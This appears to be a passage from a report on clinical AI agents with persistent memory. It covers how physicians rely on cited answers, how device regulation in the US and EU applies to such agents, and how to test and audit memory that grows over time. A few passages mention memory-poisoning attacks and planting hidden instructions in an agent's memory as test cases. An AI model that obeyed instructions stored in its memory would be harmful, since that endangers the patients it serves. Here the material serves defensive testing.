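A link to the source makes an item quicker to check, but it can also make a wrong item more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians and an AI system that answered dermatology questions with citations. The physicians answered each question alone, saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could then change their own answer. The errors were the system's own, not planted. Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

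In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the system was wrong. When the physician thought none of the sources supported the system's answer, she kept her own in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When at least one source seemed to support it, she kept her own in only 8 of 23 (34.8%).

Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Some physicians may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. The numbers are also small. Still, the physicians had reason to pay attention to sources, since the system was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time when they did not.

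Outdated facts would be especially hard to catch by checking the cited source. If an agent shows last year's cardiology letter beside "takes warfarin", the letter supports the item. The nurse also needs to see the letter's date and any later entry that conflicts with it, such as a pharmacy record of apixaban. After their study, Small and colleagues worked with Epic to add citations to its hospital summaries, but do not report whether doctors then caught more errors.

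### Asking for confirmation only of high-risk items

Confirming everything would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI drafts for 24 cases as about equal in quality to their own work. They reported no real time savings, because they were responsible for the result and still had to check all of it.

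Suppose a clinic's agent phones 1,000 patients a month and stores three new items after each call. At 30 seconds per item, a nurse would spend 25 hours a month confirming them. If a tenth of the items concerned medicines, allergies and diagnoses, and she confirmed only those, she would need two and a half hours. But the software would have to recognise which items were risky, and that can depend on the patient. "Eats spinach every day" is harmless for most people but matters for someone on warfarin.

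*CARE* (2026) comes closest to testing selective checking. Its system flags possible errors in AI summaries of medical documents. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, made 75 reviews, and the researchers randomly chose which ones showed flags. Without flags, the clinicians found 50.4% of the important omissions that an AI model had identified in advance. With flags, they found 60.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's main result, 79.0%, also counts omissions that the software flagged but the clinician may have ignored.

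The flags had less benefit for the edited summaries. Editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points whether or not clinicians saw flags. Clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of false sentences when they saw flags and 47% when they didn't, but they edited flagged and unflagged sentences at similar rates, so the flags may not explain the difference. Reviews took just over 11 minutes either way.

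Reviews averaged 25 omission flags, and fewer than one in five flags pointed to a real omission. At that rate clinicians may stop reading the flags, a problem known as alert fatigue. Stricter settings would produce fewer flags but miss more errors, and long records make this trade-off worse. For hospital stays whose notes averaged 358 sentences, *CARE* showed the reviewer 236 of those sentences and still missed at least one omission in 94% of cases. Fox and colleagues found that the number of errors an AI checker reports also depends on how its instructions are worded.

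Useful alerts also take up clinicians' time. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a tool that gives clinicians feedback on possible mistakes during real visits. Clinicians felt it improved care, but the more often it raised a concern, the more time they spent with the patient relative to colleagues who did not see its feedback.

A hospital could instead let clinicians report wrong items when they notice them. This takes little effort, but clinicians may stop sending reports. Yuksel (2025) describes an assistant that a European university hospital tested with 28 physicians and then opened to all staff. It gained 1,028 users, but the volume of feedback was lower than in the pilot. Reports could therefore drop even if the agent is making as many errors as before.

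### Reading memories back to the patient

An agent could begin a call by checking the most important items in its memory with the patient. Patients, including those who never log in to a portal, could then correct errors before the agent used them. No published test appears to have measured how many false memories patients catch this way.

The wording of the agent's questions would probably matter. A patient may say yes to "You're still taking your warfarin, aren't you?" out of politeness, whereas "Which medicines did you take this morning?" requires her to supply the answer. The open question takes longer, and the agent could mishear the reply. A patient who has just left hospital may not know which of her old tablets the new ones replace, so the agent should refer any conflict with the pharmacy record to a clinician rather than rely on her answer to settle it.

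Reading back 22 memories at ten seconds each would also add nearly four minutes to every call, and calls in the Polaris study averaged 15.5 minutes. Asking only about medicines, allergies and recent changes would be quicker but leave the other items unchecked. The agent would also first have to confirm who was on the line, or it could tell a patient's sister that the patient is pregnant.

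## When is a clinical agent with memory a medical device?

Whether software is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do, so adding persistent memory does not by itself make an agent a device. In the United States, AI is a device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a think tank. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, does not typically regulate AI for scheduling or billing. An agent that remembers that a patient prefers morning appointments is therefore not a device, but one that uses its memory to tell a patient how much warfarin to take almost certainly is.

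In 2016, Congress excluded five kinds of software function from the definition of a device. The FDA's slides *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) list them as administrative support, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the storage or display of data, and some clinical decision support. A database that only stores and displays test results can fall under the storage exclusion. An agent that chooses what to keep from a conversation and rewords it does more than store data, so its maker would find it harder to claim that exclusion.

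One product can combine device and non-device functions, and the FDA judges each function separately. When the agency reviews a device function, the law lets it consider how the product's other functions affect that function. The FDA can therefore review a memory store that is not a device if a device function reads from it.

### The four criteria for clinical decision support

Clinical decision support escapes device regulation only if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January with a minor correction, explains how the agency interprets them:

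1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

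Memory can affect whether an agent meets the first criterion, because the individual readings it stores could gradually become a pattern. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. In the FDA's examples, software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests can be exempt, while software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings from the EHR is a device. The agency acknowledges a continuum and does not specify how many readings make a pattern. Weights recorded on monthly calls would probably not count as one.

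### What the January 2026 guidance relaxed

The main change concerns software that gives a doctor a single recommendation. Under the previous guidance, from 2022, such software was a device because it did not offer a list of options. It is still legally a device, but the FDA now does not intend to enforce the device requirements ("enforcement discretion") if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

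*The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, an analysis by the consultancy Hardian Health, cautions that software still fails the third criterion if it gives a single answer and leaves out other appropriate options. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, adds that the FDA does not define how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. An agent with memory could base that decision on a stored error. For example, if it has wrongly recorded a penicillin allergy, it may rule out the usual antibiotics and present the only remaining one as the obvious choice.

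The FDA also softened its position on risk scores. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the 2022 version treated a risk score for a specific disease as grounds for failing the third criterion. The agency now exercises enforcement discretion for some scores, including one that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It does not do so for predictions about the next 24 hours, because the doctor may have too little time to review the basis for them. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA can withdraw its discretion later.

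The FDA also made smaller changes. It now accepts a more general description of how software works, and advises makers to put the most relevant information first to avoid overloading clinicians. It moved its objection to software for urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, which makes little practical difference.

The guidance does not discuss how the criteria apply to AI. At an FDA town hall in March 2026, however, an official said that software using a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations.

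### Advice to patients and the general wellness policy

Tools that advise patients generally fall outside the exemption because the third criterion covers only recommendations to healthcare professionals. For example, the FDA considers software that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes to be a device. According to Covington, earlier drafts of the guidance proposed enforcement discretion for some consumer tools, but the 2022 and 2026 versions omitted it. One reason for stricter treatment is that patients may be less able than clinicians to recognise errors, a point raised in an FDA discussion paper covered by *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

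Under *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA also does not intend to check whether a low-risk product for patients meets device requirements if its maker intends it only for general wellness. Such a product can promote sleep or a balanced diet, and its maker can claim that these habits may help people live well with type 2 diabetes. The maker cannot claim that the product treats obesity or an anxiety disorder.

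The January 2026 version of this policy also covers some wearable sensors that estimate blood pressure or other measurements for wellness purposes. These products can display trends and summaries over time, so keeping old readings does not disqualify them. They can also suggest that a user see a professional when a reading is outside the wellness range, but they cannot name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give ongoing alerts to manage a condition. Gonzalez and Newberger expect that telling people to seek medical advice without saying why will confuse them.

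An agent that remembers that a patient enjoys gardening and encourages her to go outside more could qualify as a wellness product. The Polaris 3.0 agent's advice to check weight daily would be harder to fit under the policy, because its purpose is to detect fluid retention. So would the Hims agent's linking of a patient's nausea to a recent dose increase. Both agents use memory to help manage a medical condition or its treatment.

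### Four agents with the same memory

Suppose a hospital gives four agents access to one patient memory. It contains "takes warfarin" for the woman who has switched to apixaban. The agents would probably have the following status in the United States:

| Agent | How it uses the item | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Note writer | Lists warfarin in a draft visit note | Not a device if it only documents the visit |
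| Chart summariser | Tells a doctor that the woman takes warfarin | Not a device if it meets all four criteria |
| Adviser to doctors | Recommends options for monitoring her warfarin | Not a device if it meets all four criteria |
| Caller | Tells the woman to keep taking warfarin | Device |

The note writer has the strongest case for avoiding regulation. Covington reports that the FDA has previously treated functions that facilitate clinical documentation as administrative support, although its view of the full range of such tools is unclear. A note writer that also suggests a diagnosis would provide decision support. A note writer could also add a diagnosis by mistake, as in the Norwegian Directorate of Health's example of a consultation summary that contains a diagnosis nobody discussed.

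For the chart summariser, the FDA lists "patient data reports and summaries" among the functions that can meet the third criterion. Hardian Health presents this as a clarification that helps summarising tools, but FDA staff said at the town hall that the examples in this part of the guidance were unchanged, apart from a new one about cancer drugs. The examples are also narrow, such as a function that recommends assessments before a patient leaves hospital and another that gathers possible instructions for care after an operation. A summary of years of illness would still have to meet the other criteria, including independent review.

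Whether the adviser is a medical device depends on the advice it gives. It could offer a doctor several ways to monitor an anticoagulant and remain exempt. But the FDA classes software as a device if it uses a heart failure patient's daily heart rate, oxygen level or similar data to predict a hospital admission. An adviser that detected a man's worsening breathlessness between March and April, and warned his doctor that he might soon need hospital care, would probably be a device too.

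The caller fails the third criterion because it advises the woman herself. If it only reminded her of an appointment, it could count as administrative support.

The same false item could therefore harm the woman through any of the four agents, but only the caller is clearly subject to device rules. The note writer could also put warfarin into the chart, where the other agents would find it. If one company sold all four agents as a single product, the FDA could examine how the note writer affected the caller. But if they came from different companies, a review of the caller might not cover the note writer.

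Makers also initially decide for themselves whether their software is exempt. They can ask the FDA for its view, but they do not need a ruling before selling a product they consider exempt.

### Can a doctor independently review a stored summary?

Suppose the adviser recommends a clotting test and gives "takes warfarin" as the reason. The doctor can follow the reasoning, but she cannot judge whether the woman still takes warfarin without knowing where the item came from and when it was recorded.

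To satisfy the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers:

- state the software's purpose, intended users and patients
- identify the medical information it needs, how users should obtain it and what quality it requires
- describe in plain language how they developed and validated the software
- show relevant facts about the patient with each recommendation, including anything missing or unexpected.

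For example, software that reads a patient's record and lists follow-up options after a mammogram fails the standard, partly because the doctor cannot tell which information the software considered or which variables most influenced the result. In a second example, software suggests follow-up options based on the average daily steps of a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. It meets the standard because it shows the step count and measurement date, explains how it collects the data, and points out problems such as missing days.

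A memory that says only "takes warfarin", without a source or date, seems inadequate because the doctor does not know whether it came from the patient, her brother or an old letter. The FDA also expects that the inputs behind a recommendation "do not omit material information", and the switch to apixaban is material. With a design like Polaris 3.0, which supplies every memory at once, the doctor also could not tell which memories influenced the recommendation.

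A maker could reply that the FDA does not explicitly require a link from every patient fact to its source. The agency's advice to display sources prominently concerns reference information such as drug labelling, and it accepts other methods that allow independent review. Doctors already rely on medication lists in the chart without tracing every entry, and this doctor could ask the woman what she takes or check with the pharmacy.

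This reply is weaker for agent memory than for the chart. A chart entry normally has an author and a date and belongs to the official record. If the doctor has to phone the pharmacy to find out whether the recommendation has any basis, the software has not given her enough to review it. Software therefore probably fails the criterion when its recommendation depends on a stored summary shown without its source. It would be much more likely to meet the criterion if it also showed the original words, their date and any conflicting entry. None of the FDA's examples concerns an agent's memory, so the agency could take a different view.

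The criterion also concerns the review that the maker intends to make possible, which doctors may not carry out. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason for considering the level of automation and the urgency of a decision. But its official said at the town hall that the FDA has no specific recommendations on usability tests for this criterion, although it may ask for results if it doubts that a product is exempt. A maker could still have an argument for exemption even if few doctors open the links to sources that it provides.

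### The EU rules

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whether software is a device also depends on the maker's intended purpose, but there is no equivalent exemption for advice a doctor can review. Software that only stores data or performs a simple search is generally not a device, but software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment normally is, even if a doctor makes the final decision. The adviser that might be exempt in the United States would therefore usually be a device in the EU. The chart summariser could be one too, if its maker intended it to select information for treatment decisions.

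Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation determines the risk class of software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software is in class I. Bad advice about warfarin can cause a fatal bleed, so an agent that gives such advice could belong in one of the higher classes. For class IIa and above, an independent organisation authorised by a government, called a notified body, must assess the maker's compliance. Makers of class I software generally assess their own compliance.

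The class also affects which AI rules apply. Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if a third party has to assess it, which generally excludes class I software. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, automatic logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a political agreement in May 2026 settled that these duties apply to products that the device rules already cover. Some lawyers had questioned whether they should.

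The amendment that followed, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. EU lawmakers adopted it on 8 July 2026, with effect from 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, among which the law firm CMS names medical devices. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) also gives the 2028 date for devices. The original date for such products was 2 August 2027, so their makers gained a year.

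The amendment reduced the AI Act obligations for machinery more substantially by moving machinery to a different part of the Act, but it did not move medical devices. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a new mechanism that lets the European Commission limit the Act's application where a sector's own law already contains equivalent AI requirements. The amendment also narrowed the definition of a "safety component". This should matter little for an agent that is itself the device, since it can be high-risk without being a component of anything else.

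The device rules are also under revision. A Commission official told a meeting covered by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that proposed changes to Rule 11 would align the classes more closely with clinical risk and keep software with limited impact on patients out of higher classes. If the changes moved some software from class IIa to class I, that software could be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties. The proposal would also make the device regulations the main source of AI requirements for medical devices.

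None of this is law yet. According to a progress report by the Council of the EU, the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. The Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text. A company planning for August 2028 may therefore see the rules change again before then.

### Note-writing tools in the UK

In April 2025, NHS England advised that an AI scribe that only produces a transcript, which a clinician can easily verify, is unlikely to be a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably is. It told NHS organisations to look for at least class I status with the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Class I is the lowest risk class, and makers can generally declare their own compliance.

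By that test, the note writer would probably be a device in England, though it might not be one in the United States. A version that added items from memory would be even less like a transcript, because the clinician could not check those items by listening to the consultation again.

### Who welcomes lighter rules, and who sees gaps

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that the January 2026 changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". According to Covington, critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions Congress never wrote into the law and discouraged useful products. Their objection to requiring lists of options is persuasive, because adding unsuitable drugs to a list does not make a patient safer if only one drug suits her.

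In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to beneficial tools and discourage investment. It also wants the FDA not to call functions "devices" if they fall outside the legal definition, which would matter to makers of note-writing software and memory stores.

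The industry association MedTech Europe wanted the AI requirements for devices applied through the existing device regulations, so that companies would have a single route to compliance. Its paper *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* describes this as a way to give manufacturers legal certainty while patients keep the assurance of requirements that cover a tool's whole lifecycle. Responding to the May 2026 agreement in *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the association complained that industrial AI won an exemption after pressure from Germany but medical devices did not.

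The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026) takes the opposite view in its position on the device revision, and argues that the AI Act's requirements on transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity should continue to apply to devices. It notes that the Act already contains simplifications for devices, and that the Commission has published guidance on how the two sets of rules fit together. It prefers more guidance to another change in the law because it considers stable legislation necessary.

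Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software. But they question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated the software. They also find it unusual that the FDA made such substantial changes without asking for public comment. Their concern about validation applies equally to memory, because a maker that considers its advisory agent exempt does not have to show the FDA how often the agent stores false items or fails to replace old ones.

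Agents are even harder to fit into the existing categories because they can act without a clinician reviewing each step. The FDA has asked whether this calls for additional oversight, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, proposes a separate regulatory system for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he argues Congress should neither leave such models unregulated nor have the FDA treat them as commercial devices. Three experts interviewed by RAPS supported the plan. It could cover an agent that a teaching hospital built for its own wards, but not one it bought from a company.

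## How can a system be approved if its memory keeps changing?

Suppose the company whose agent phones the woman on apixaban asks the FDA for permission to sell it. The company tests the agent on 500 simulated patients while its memory is almost empty, freezes the model's weights and submits the results. A year later the weights are the same, but the agent has a file on everyone it phones, and two women with the same illness may get different answers to the same question.

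Two formulas separate what stays fixed from what changes. If m(n) is a patient's memory after n calls, then

answer at call n + 1 = A(question, items retrieved from m(n))

m(n + 1) = W(m(n), conversation at call n + 1)

The maker designs the model with its instructions (A) and the rules for writing to memory (W). Both can stay the same for years while the memory's contents (m) change at every call. A memory of only twenty yes-or-no facts has more than a million possible states (2^20), so testing them all is impractical.

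Device regulation was designed for more stable products. The law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* contrasts the traditional approach for "locked" algorithms with software that keeps learning. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, mostly through the 510(k) pathway, which requires a moderate-risk device to be "substantially equivalent" to one legally on sale. An agent could meet that test on the day of the comparison and behave differently a year later. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that under the FDA's quality rules, a design change triggers new verification after release, but a generative AI device may drift without any distinct change.

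### Is a memory write a change to the device?

A manufacturer generally has to file a new submission with the FDA if it changes a 510(k) device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA does not appear to have decided whether an agent's updates to its own memory can count as such changes.

The best argument for treating a write to patient memory as ordinary data comes from older devices. A nurse who enters a patient's weight into an infusion pump changes the dose but not the rule that calculates it, which the maker has already tested. A memory entry such as "takes apixaban" is a similar input. Treating each write as a device change would also be unworkable, since an agent that stores three items after each of 1,000 monthly calls would make 3,000 changes a month.

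The best counterargument is that a pump accepts a number within a fixed range, while a language model accepts any text. If the agent stores "do not remind her about blood tests", the effect could be the same as if the maker had added that sentence to the agent's instructions. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA counts prompts among the components through which a generative AI device can change. The agent also chooses and words what it stores, whereas a nurse enters the weight into the pump.

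The argument for treating memory as data is stronger for facts about a single patient, because they should affect only that patient and the maker can test the rules that handle them. The argument depends on treating those rules as part of the device. A wrongly stored allergy would then be a malfunction, and the maker would have to show how often this happens. The argument also depends on keeping instructions out of memory meant for facts.

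Growth in a shared task memory is closer to retraining than to data entry, even when it improves the agent, because each stored example can affect answers about every patient. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, the same health record agent was about three times as accurate under the best rule for storing examples as under the worst. A model update with an effect that large would be hard to dismiss as data entry, although a maker could argue that stored examples resemble the saved searches and order templates that hospital staff already create in their record software. A maker could avoid the problem by fixing the examples at release and distributing tested additions as updates, but the agent would learn more slowly.

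A maker can also limit what memory can influence. In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a clinician-supervised product that uses a language model. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, describes it as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol. In such a design, a stored remark could change how the agent talks without changing the treatment rule, as long as the rule takes its facts from a checked source.

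### Predetermined change control plans

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lists changes that a maker may later make to a device without a new submission. The FDA authorises the plan together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency's final guidance from August 2025, recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
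- the methods the maker will use to develop, validate and implement them
- an assessment of their impact.

The guidance covers AI devices on the three main routes to market: 510(k), De Novo (for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk) and premarket approval (for the highest-risk devices). A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can include changes that the software makes automatically and changes that differ between sites or patients. It can't change the device's purpose. For example, a maker whose agent reminds patients about their medicines could not use a PCCP to let the agent start adjusting doses.

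According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA has also discussed plans for adaptive generative AI features. It wants makers to define the ranges within which model parameters may shift, notify users, and monitor performance across institutions and patient groups.

Changes to memory rules fit this format well. Suppose a maker wants its agent to retrieve ten stored items per question instead of five. The plan could name that change and require the new version to pass tests on a fixed set of simulated patients, with limits on how often it uses an outdated medicine record or another patient's data. The impact assessment would have to cover memory poisoning as well as accuracy, because retrieving more items helped the attack in Sunil and colleagues' small test.

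The contents of memory fit such a plan less well, because nobody can list in advance what patients will say or which examples an agent will store. A plan could instead describe a procedure. For example, the agent might set new task examples aside. Once a week, the software would add them to a copy of the agent, test the copy on a fixed set of questions, and add the examples to the working agent only if the score did not fall. The FDA has not publicly said whether it would accept such a plan. The procedure could miss a bad example if none of the test questions resembled it.

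There are few precedents for approving a system whose memory keeps changing. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Dabek and colleagues examined predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) from 2023 to 2025. They found that most makers of AI devices were not using them, and called this a "missed opportunity".

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the maker sets it out in advance and documents it at the first assessment. It is debatable whether an agent with a frozen model and a growing memory "continues to learn".

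### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions about devices that use generative AI. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency states on the paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper proposes no policy change and does not address whether the approaches it discusses would need new legal authority. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. After a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the main guidance documents took years to appear.

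The FDA suggests judging the risk of each function on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts. It may only offer information, such as a cardiovascular risk score, or it may direct an action, such as urging a patient to seek emergency care. It may also act itself, with or without a clinician's supervision. The second scale is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. In an FDA comparison reported in Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

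An agent that tells the woman to keep taking warfarin is directing an action that could cause severe harm. The FDA is also considering whether advice to patients is riskier than the same advice to clinicians. It notes that a chatbot can begin with general information and become more directive as the interaction continues. With memory, that shift could happen over months. An agent that only recorded a patient's dose in March might use that record in June to tell the patient to change the dose.

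The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to testing devices, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. The maker would first run benchmarks, which are standard tests outside the clinic, and then confirm performance under more realistic conditions. Innolitics lists ten elements for the benchmarks, including recognising emergencies, clinical knowledge, dose calculations, consistency across repeated runs, and the ability to plan and use tools safely. The maker would test the finished product, not just the underlying model.

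None of the ten elements in that list concerns memory between sessions. The nearest are performance in long conversations and resistance to drifting out of scope over many turns, and an agent with nothing stored in memory could pass both. The analyses by the law firms Arnold & Porter, Covington, Crowell & Moring and WSGR do not mention persistent memory either. Crowell & Moring do list retrieval strategies among the features that may change after release, but that would cover the rules for selecting memories, not what the agent has stored. The FDA wants tests of the device as the maker has configured it for real use, but for an agent with memory, this could mean its state on the first day of use or a year later.

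The methods for clinical confirmation are past patient data, "shadow deployment", trained actors, clinicians' review of real cases, and prospective studies. Shadow deployment looks particularly useful for testing memory. The agent works in a live clinic but its outputs do not affect care, so it could accumulate months of records without putting patients at risk. But its notes would not enter the chart, so the test could not reveal what happens when an agent's mistake is recorded there and is later mistaken for evidence.

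### Monitoring after release

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. WSGR describes three ways to monitor a system. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a change of model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. The maker could also look for drift caused by changes in patients, data or model components. The FDA asks whether supervisory software could do some of this monitoring, and how anyone would evaluate that software.

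Each method would need to be adapted for memory. Repeated benchmarks would miss errors that build up in the memory store if every run started with an empty store. A clinician reviewing the advice "keep taking your warfarin" would need to see what the agent had retrieved to tell why it gave that advice. If a false item affected only one patient, the fall in average performance might be too small to notice.

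Changes to the underlying model are a separate problem, because many device makers rent a model from another company, which can alter it. The FDA asks how makers should detect and evaluate such changes. It is considering several levels of control, from a record in the maker's own quality system to advance FDA authorisation. Model developers could also voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including commitments to give notice of updates.

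A model update can change how an agent handles memory even if the maker doesn't change the memory software. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, models differed widely in how readily they stored false items. A maker should therefore rerun its memory tests after every model change, using both new memory stores and ones the previous model filled.

The FDA also asks whether agents need extra evaluation because they take multi-step actions and use outside tools, but as Covington notes, the agency proposes no separate framework for them.

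### Disagreements in the comments

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

People disagree about who should answer for a device's performance. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible, because they consider the makers best equipped to evaluate their tools. This is persuasive for the rules for writing and retrieving memories, which a clinic can neither see nor change. But a maker may be unable to detect that a medication record is out of date unless the clinic supplies current prescriptions, so the two would have to share some of the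 work. In an earlier consultation, in December 2025, the AHA, which represents US hospitals, also asked for monitoring standards for vendors and developers.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the two scales but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. It fears that sharp boundaries would lead makers to design around categories rather than risk. It also objects to treating tools for patients as riskier by default, arguing that a tool that collects information for a future visit differs greatly from one that recommends an immediate medication change. However, an agent with memory can use information it collected for a visit in advice it gives much later, so its maker would need to assess both uses.

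The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as responding appropriately "as new information emerges". Testing that task over several visits would come close to testing memory.

There is also disagreement about whether regulators should accept monitoring after release in place of evidence before it. Innolitics, which helps companies with FDA submissions, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release captures one version at one moment, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Lenz replies that the FDA has been reluctant to accept this trade in practice, although its older guidance allows for it, and that the new monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

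A one-month study can't reveal an error that appears in the tenth month, and monitoring would find it only after patients had been exposed to it. A simulation can run a year of visits before release, so the case for accepting more uncertainty is weaker for memory errors that a simulation could reveal.

Before the paper appeared, industry and medical groups already disagreed about whether existing rules were adequate. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that the device industry association AdvaMed considered the FDA's powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways.

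The FDA does not appear to have issued anything further on generative AI devices by early December 2026. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper was meant to inform future guidance.

### How to test a memory that grows

A useful test has to last long enough for errors to accumulate. Under the rates first assumed in the illustrative model of error build-up, a maker that stopped testing after five calls would see only about a tenth of the false items that a patient's memory would eventually hold. MedMemoryBench simulates a year of conversations, which shows that longer tests are feasible.

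Testers can also measure how quickly a system gets rid of errors by planting some themselves. Suppose they put one false item in the memory of each of N simulated patients, and S of those items remain after n calls. If each call removes the same share d of the remaining items, then

d = 1 − (S/N)^(1/n)

If 157 of 200 items remained after 12 monthly calls, each call would have removed about 2%. If the system removed half at each call, probably none would be left. The planted errors should include an outdated medicine, a relative's illness recorded as the patient's, a hidden instruction and a fact from a record that someone later withdraws. Testers should calculate d separately for each kind, since a system might catch most outdated medicines but no misattributed illnesses.

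The testers should also plant unusual but true items, because a system could otherwise score well by deleting anything doubtful. To measure the effect of memory, they could test the system on the same patients with its memory empty, with it correct, and with it containing the planted error. They would have to repeat each run, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

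### Replaying and reporting an incident

Suppose the woman takes warfarin with her apixaban after a call in June and goes to hospital with a bleed. To find out whether the agent's memory contributed, an investigator would need a snapshot of the system at the time of the call:

- everything in her memory, with the source and date of each item
- the items the agent retrieved, in the order the model received them
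- the versions of the model, instructions and memory rules
- the conversation and any results from tools, such as a record search.

The investigator could then run the call 100 times with "takes warfarin" in memory and 100 times without it. If the agent recommended warfarin in 90 runs with the item and 2 without it, the item would be a likely cause. This test may be impossible if the company that supplies the model has withdrawn the version in use that day, and it is impossible if the agent overwrote the item in July and kept no earlier version. A log of every change, as in Yang and colleagues' hospital design, would allow someone to reconstruct the memory without storing a full copy after each call. The log and the full copies would both contain sensitive information, so access to either would need strict limits.

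An adverse event report should identify the false item, when the agent stored it and which version of the write rules was in use. The maker could then search for other patients with the same kind of error. At present, US device makers must generally report to the FDA within 30 days when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report some malfunctions that could contribute to such harm if they happened again. The standard form has fields for details such as the model, the serial number and a description of the event, but no dedicated field for the contents of an agent's memory. If the agent is exempt from device rules, its maker does not have to file these reports.

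No regulator appears to require all the parts of such a test, although FDA reviewers can ask an individual maker for more evidence:

| Part of the test | Current general requirements | Related ideas in the FDA's 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
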